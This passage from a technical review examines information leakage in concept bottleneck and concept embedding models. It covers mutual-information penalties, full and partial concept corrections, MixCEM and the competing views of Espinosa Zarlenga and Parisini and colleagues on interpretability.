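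The penalty barely reduced concept accuracy, which fell only from 96.3% to 95.8% on the bird data even at high γ. At low and medium γ, minimal CBMs also benefited more from corrections than the other models, especially when users corrected only some of the concepts. Ordinary CBMs sometimes got worse after several corrections.

### Unreliable estimates and dependent concepts

The minimal CBM avoids estimating mutual information during training, but the penalty of Zabounidis and colleagues depends on such an estimate. The estimate is only as accurate as the network that predicts the side channel from the concepts. If that network misses a relationship between the two, the penalty does not discourage it, and training may even favour codes that the network cannot detect.

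Estimates also become biased as the number of dimensions grows, so a difference between the estimates for a single number and a long vector could reflect their dimensions instead of leakage. For this reason, Parisini and colleagues gave up comparing the 16-number concept vectors of CEMs with the true concepts.

Estimates of mutual information can be unreliable even for small representations. Zabounidis and colleagues tested how well these estimates predicted accuracy after correct interventions. On CIFAR-100, they explained 88% of the variation in accuracy among models with eight side-channel units, but only 10% among models with one. On the bird dataset, they explained 2% with two units and 60% with 64. A low estimate from one model is therefore weak evidence that its side channel is free of leakage.

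When the true concepts depend on each other, minimising the mutual information between concept units is a mistake even if it is estimated perfectly. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend it only "if we believe the concepts to be independent". In the whitening example, red wings and hooked beaks each occurred in half the birds and agreed in 80% of them. Two independent hard units that are each active in half the birds will agree in only 50%, so one of them must be wrong in at least 30% of birds. The minimal CBM avoids this problem by comparing each unit with its own concept, so its wing unit can predict the beak exactly as well as true wing colour does.

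Side channels have a milder version of the same problem. If yellow legs are more common among red-winged birds, a side channel that must be independent of the concepts cannot encode leg colour directly. It can encode only the information about leg colour that wing colour does not provide, so the meaning of its values may change with wing colour. In CIFAR-100, the same side-channel value could stand for a trout when the concept is "fish" and a tulip when it is "flowers". The label predictor can still use such a code, but the unit is hard for a person to name.

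## Whether leakage must be prevented when concepts are missing

In the task with eight forms of bird, a CBM that uses only the labelled wing and beak concepts has to guess the leg colour. Espinosa Zarlenga argues in a 2026 position paper that researchers should therefore stop trying to eliminate leakage and learn to control it. Parisini and colleagues instead think a task with missing concepts may be unsuitable for a concept-based model.

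### The accuracy lost by preventing leakage

The case for leakage starts from a simple limit. If the predicted concepts Ĉ contain no information about the label beyond the true concepts C, then I(Y; Ĉ | C) = 0, and

I(Y; Ĉ) ≤ I(Y; C) + I(Y; Ĉ | C) = I(Y; C)

Without leakage, the model has no more information about the label than the true concepts provide. If those concepts leave the label uncertain, only leakage can make the model more accurate. This argument doesn't apply to a complete concept set, where leakage adds no information about the label.

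Espinosa Zarlenga measured the loss of accuracy on the bird photographs by keeping 7 of the 28 groups of related attributes, which left 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds. Koh and colleagues' independent model had reached 76% with all 112 concepts, though with a different image network. As the number of concepts fell, independent CBMs lost more accuracy than CBMs whose training allows more leakage.

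Accuracy also fell when Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from soft CBMs trained with a heavily weighted concept loss, from 98.8% to 79.9% on TabularToy, from 93.5% to 68.2% on dSprites, and from 100% to 67.5% on 3dshapes.

Labelling more concepts would avoid the problem, but someone has to know which ones are missing. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for missing concepts in the relations between known ones. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. Descending below the surface shortens both distances, which the traveller can't make sense of without the concept "depth".

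Their method compares the known concepts with features that another network found without labels. It flags a feature if its relations to two known concepts conflict with the relation between those concepts. In 50 simulations, the score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one, but only when the researchers gave more weight to directions that matter for the task. The method probably wouldn't find leg colour in the eight-form task, because leg colour is unrelated to wing colour and beak shape, so it creates no conflict.

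### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information without interfering with the concepts. The definition divides each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone. In a hybrid CBM, C̄ᵢ is the labelled unit and the residual is the set of free units. Writing R for all the residual parts together, and the subscript −i for every concept except i, the two conditions are:

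- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains all the information about the label that the image has and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Each concept's own part adds as much information about the label to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the eight-form task, leg colour is the missing bit, so the residual should add one bit to the true concepts. The wing unit should also add one bit to the other units. The table shows the results for three possible free units when the wing and beak units are accurate.

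| Content of the free unit | Bits it adds to the true concepts | Bits the wing unit adds to the other units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Leg colour | 1 | 1 |
| All three features | 1 | 0 |

Only the second free unit meets both conditions. The third supplies the missing bit but also duplicates the information about the wing and beak, so a label predictor could ignore the labelled units, in which case correcting them would not change the predicted label.

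### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the model's task error after every concept has its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck for image x after someone has corrected all the concepts. In a hybrid CBM, the label predictor receives the true concepts and the free units' outputs. The full training loss is the usual joint loss plus λ_int times L_int. If λ_int grows without limit, the label predictor learns only from corrected bottlenecks, as it does in independent training.

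The paper proves that minimising L_int produces sufficiency under certain assumptions. The task loss must be cross-entropy (log loss), the label predictor must be flexible enough, and a full correction must leave a bottleneck that consists of the true concepts and the residual. The lowest loss a label predictor can reach is then

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix the first term, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the second, which is the information that sufficiency requires. In the eight-form task, the loss is one bit if the free unit is empty and zero if it contains leg colour.

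The loss is also zero if the free unit contains all three features, so L_int does not guarantee localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow from simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. Since the wing unit always contains the true wing colour when L_int is computed, the label predictor can use it there. Copying wing colour into a free unit would complicate the solution with no benefit.

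This is a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons near the end of an ordinary network, assigned each a bird concept, and trained the network with L_int but no concept loss, so only the corrections connected each neuron to its concept. The neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the species predictions. CBMs trained with a concept loss had an AUC of about 94%, so the neurons were only partly aligned with their concepts.

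The leaked information must also be stored where corrections don't erase it. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, ordinary soft CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than independent CBMs before any correction. The soft CBMs' accuracy then fell as users' corrections overwrote the units that carried the leaked information.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

The main test used the 22 bird concepts and the large hybrid CBM with 500 free units, which had barely responded to corrections when trained without L_int. As before, the last column of the table compares each model's five largest weights for a species with those of an independent CBM. It now includes the hybrid trained with L_int.

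| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUC | Shared top-five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 |
| Hybrid with L_int | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without L_int | n/a | n/a | 2.01 |

The hybrid trained with L_int agreed with an independent CBM almost as closely as two independent CBMs agreed with each other.

That hybrid also became more accurate as users corrected its concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. The free units must therefore have supplied information that the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga found that corrections led to similar improvements on four other tasks. However, one of these, with 717 kinds of scene and about 20 images of each, also needed measures to stop the free units memorising the training images.

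The gain of 26 percentage points is mostly due to concepts being missing. With all 112 concepts, Koh and colleagues' joint model was only about four points more accurate than their independent one. The result is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond to corrections.

The similar concept AUCs are weaker evidence that leakage does no damage to interpretability, because AUC misses much of the leakage that changes a unit's exact value. The weights are not conclusive either, because the largest can belong to concepts while hundreds of smaller ones together decide the answer. In an invented example, five concepts have weights of 2 and 500 free units have weights of 0.1. If every unit lies between 0 and 1, the concepts can add at most 10 to a species' score, while the free units can add up to 50. The trained hybrid's accuracy shows that its free units do contribute a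 great deal.

Espinosa Zarlenga asks why a well-trained leaky model should be considered less interpretable than an independent CBM if it does equally well on the usual measures. This is a fair challenge to researchers who judge interpretability by those measures. But Parisini and colleagues reject the measures, and their main example is a model that does very well on them.

### Concept embedding models

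Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models (CEMs) in 2022 for tasks with missing concepts. For each concept i, the network computes the present vector ĉᵢ⁺ and the absent vector ĉᵢ⁻ from the image, often with 16 numbers each. A scoring layer uses both vectors to compute the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)ĉᵢ⁻

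If the model gives "red wing" a probability of 0.1 and a user corrects it to 1, the label predictor receives the vector for "present" instead of a mixture that is 90% the vector for "absent". Training applies such corrections at random, typically to a quarter of the concepts, which approximates L_int.

The concept loss applies only to the probability, so two red-winged birds can have different present vectors. The image determines both of a concept's vectors, so either can also encode leg colour or the species. With 22 concepts and 16 numbers per concept, the label predictor receives 352 numbers that can carry such information.

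Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs on TabularToy, dSprites and 3dshapes with different weights on the concept loss and different rates of random correction. If a vector represented only a yes-or-no concept, its values should form two groups, but at every setting they tried, the vectors also grouped by the task label and the other concepts. CEMs whose vectors carried more information about the label were more accurate on the task, while concept accuracy did not follow task accuracy.

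Increasing the weight on the concept loss reduces leakage in an ordinary CBM, but in CEMs it reduced leakage in the concept probabilities and increased it in the vectors. Each vector became more informative about its own concept and also about the others, even though the true concepts were nearly or completely unrelated. A user who reads the probabilities would therefore see cleaner values even though the label predictor was using leakier vectors.

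These datasets were artificial and had complete concept sets, and the measurements for the vectors had no baseline from the true concepts. Still, the groups are hard to explain without leakage. *Measuring What Matters*, a separate benchmark, found about twice as much leakage in a CEM as in an ordinary CBM, with a CTL of 0.098 compared with 0.052 and an ICL of 0.024 compared with 0.012. However, each figure comes from a single training run.

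Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who invented CEMs, had seen similar groups in the vectors for "has white wings". Birds with white wings were separate from the others, and birds of the same species lay close together within each group. The researchers took this as a sign that the vectors had learned a useful hierarchy. They also found that CEMs tolerated a few mistaken corrections, and suggested that the vector for the wrong value still contains information about the task.

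Accuracy also stayed almost the same when they removed up to 90% of the bird concepts from training. Parisini and colleagues cite this as evidence that CEMs depend on leakage, but a designer with few concept labels would want this result. The two groups largely agree on what CEMs do but disagree on whether it is a fault. Parisini and colleagues argue that a linear label predictor does not help here, because its weights apply to individual numbers in the vectors, and a person cannot interpret those numbers.

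### Shortcuts and changed data

Leaked information can be a shortcut, such as a forest background that happens to accompany one species in the training photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga wants researchers to study shortcuts separately from leakage, since all deep networks can learn them. But protection against shortcuts is one reason to use a concept bottleneck. In an independent CBM with hard concepts, the background can affect the predicted label only by making the model mispredict a concept, which a user can see and correct. A free unit can pass information about the background directly to the label predictor, and the user can't correct it.

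Changes in the images cause a related problem, which *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) calls leakage poisoning. In tests on bird photographs, a CEM was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even after every concept had been corrected, because the selected vectors still depend on the noisy image. An ordinary CBM was equally accurate on both after full correction, which replaces its whole bottleneck with fixed values.

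They propose a minimum standard for any kind of image. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible prediction from the corrected concepts alone. A leaky model can fail this test because the rest of its bottleneck may mislead the label predictor.

Their solution, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed present vector and a fixed absent vector, then adds a residual that depends on the image:

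cᵢ = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ(x)

This formula applies to the present and absent vectors separately. The fixed vector is c̄ᵢ, the residual is rᵢ(x), and H(p̂ᵢ) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. The model keeps 92% of the residual at a predicted probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Noisy images tend to make concept predictions less certain, so the model uses less leaked information when that information is likely to be unreliable.

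Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM was more accurate after corrections than strong alternatives on both ordinary and altered images, which partly answers the concern about changed data. MixCEM probably offers less protection against a background shortcut. A bird in an unfamiliar setting may still have clearly visible wings, so the model would remain confident and keep the residual.

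### An accurate correction that makes the answer worse

Verghese and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether sufficiency and localisation are enough to make corrections safe. They prove that even when both conditions nearly hold, an accurate correction can do arbitrarily large harm. The researchers include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a co-author of the 2025 paper by Parisini and colleagues.

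The construction needs one known concept and one missing feature. Suppose the label is a score that adds 1 point for red wings and 10 for yellow legs, so a bird with both scores 11. Half the birds have red wings and, independently, half have yellow legs. The model gets wing colour wrong for a small share p of birds.

The free unit encodes leg colour indirectly. It outputs 1 if exactly one of "the model predicts red wings" and "the legs are yellow" is true, and 0 otherwise. The label predictor can work out the leg colour by combining this output with the predicted wing colour. The table shows an example in which a bird has red wings and yellow legs, but the model predicts the wing colour incorrectly.

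| | Wing unit | Free unit | Inferred legs | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | Not red | 1 | Yellow | 10 | 1 |
| After correction | Red | 1 | Black | 1 | 10 |

Correcting the wing prediction fixes a mistake of 1 point but creates one of 10 points, because the free unit's output worked only with the original, mistaken wing prediction.

If the model misjudges 1% of wings, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Yet localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of one. Localisation misses the problem because it compares amounts of information. The wing unit adds one bit about the label, as it should, but that bit also makes it possible to decode the leg colour.

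In general, if yellow legs are worth b points, the correction raises the average squared error by (b² − 1)p. A small enough p brings sufficiency as close to perfect as desired, and a large enough b then makes this increase exceed any limit. The theorem therefore shows that benign leakage, as originally defined, can be harmful.

However, "any amount" depends on the scale of the label. The variance of the score is (1 + b²)/4, so the added error is always less than 4p times the variance, and in the example it is about 4% of the variance. The proof shows that a correction can make a small error many times larger, but not that a model with rare concept errors can lose most of its accuracy through corrections.

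Espinosa Zarlenga had already cautioned that the two conditions alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the label predictor. The full-intervention loss, L_int, would discourage this particular code. A free unit that stored leg colour directly would reduce the error after correction to zero, so training would favour it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether L_int makes corrections safe in practice.

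### Partial corrections on bird photographs

L_int considers only the case in which a user has corrected every concept. Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_{S ∪ {i}} − ℓ_S)

Here ℓ_S is the task loss after the user has corrected the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to be corrected. If no single correction ever raised the average loss, no sequence of corrections could raise it either. There are too many sequences to check, so the researchers sample a few steps at random from each batch of images during training. They also prevent the penalty from changing the concept predictions directly, since the model could otherwise lower it by predicting the concepts less accurately.

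They first trained 10,500 small hybrids on artificial data with five known concepts and between two and fifteen missing ones. Without either loss, 84% of correction sequences passed through a state that was worse than no correction. With L_int, correcting every known concept no longer did harm on average, but some partial corrections still did. The monotonic loss greatly reduced the harm from partial corrections, while L_int worked better for full ones. Full correction did more harm when the label depended more on the missing concepts.

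For the bird photographs, they chose 80 sets of 50 concepts that varied in how much they revealed about the species. For each set they trained three hybrids with 32 free units and corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders. Without either new loss term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average log loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the log loss by 0.0019. The table shows the intermediate results.

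| Training | Sequences with a harmful state | Largest rise in loss | Species accuracy before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With L_int | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.21% |
| With L_int and L_mono | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.11% |

The third column gives the largest rise found in any sampled sequence, averaged over the 80 concept sets. Accuracy was 77.94% without either loss, so preventing most of the harm barely lowered accuracy. However, concept predictions became slightly worse with L_int, and the monotonic loss reversed only part of that decline.

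The figure of 91.2% makes the problem sound larger than it was on average, because the researchers counted a sequence as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point before the last correction. A rise of 0.0054 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct species fell by about half a percent in relative terms. However, the loss is averaged over all the test photographs, so a correction could make the predictions for a few birds much worse while barely changing the average.

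Causes other than leakage may also explain some of the harm. Verghese and colleagues corrected attributes one at a time, so if a model mistook a red wing for a brown one, the wing could briefly be marked as both colours. Espinosa Zarlenga corrected all the attributes in a group, such as wing colour, together, which avoids these impossible combinations. The bird study also used attribute labels for individual photographs, which are less consistent than labels for whole species, so some corrections may have introduced errors.

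The weight on L_int was 1 in this study, compared with 5 for the hybrid in Espinosa Zarlenga's test. A larger weight might have helped, but partial corrections also continued to do harm in the artificial data, where the weights went up to 1,000. So a model that improves when someone corrects all its concepts can still get worse after the first few corrections, and a designer has to test for this separately.

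### What the concepts should explain

The remaining disagreement is about what makes a concept-based model interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga judges interpretability by whether the concepts are accurate, whether correcting them improves the answer, and whether the label predictor gives the concepts sensible weights. Parisini and colleagues require the concepts to account for the whole decision, which they may not do even in a model that meets Espinosa Zarlenga's criteria.

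An ideal hybrid for the eight-form task would have accurate wing and beak units and a free unit that contains only leg colour. It would identify every form, and each correction would have the intended effect. But if a biologist asked why it chose the yellow-legged form with red wings and a hooked beak, the named concepts would explain only why it ruled out six of the eight forms. The choice between the last two would depend on the free unit, which has no name.

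Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions in this situation either. Such a model cannot fully explain the correct label, since wing and beak don't determine it, but it can fully explain its own prediction. For example, an independent hard CBM gives the two remaining forms equal probability. This answer is less useful, but the model's two concepts explain it completely.

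The choice therefore depends on what the model is for. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people rarely accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability, and cites user studies in support. A birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species and to be able to correct obvious mistakes would have good reason to prefer the hybrid. A hospital that must justify each diagnosis from named findings has a stronger reason to reject it, because a doctor can't check the part of the decision that isn't based on those findings.
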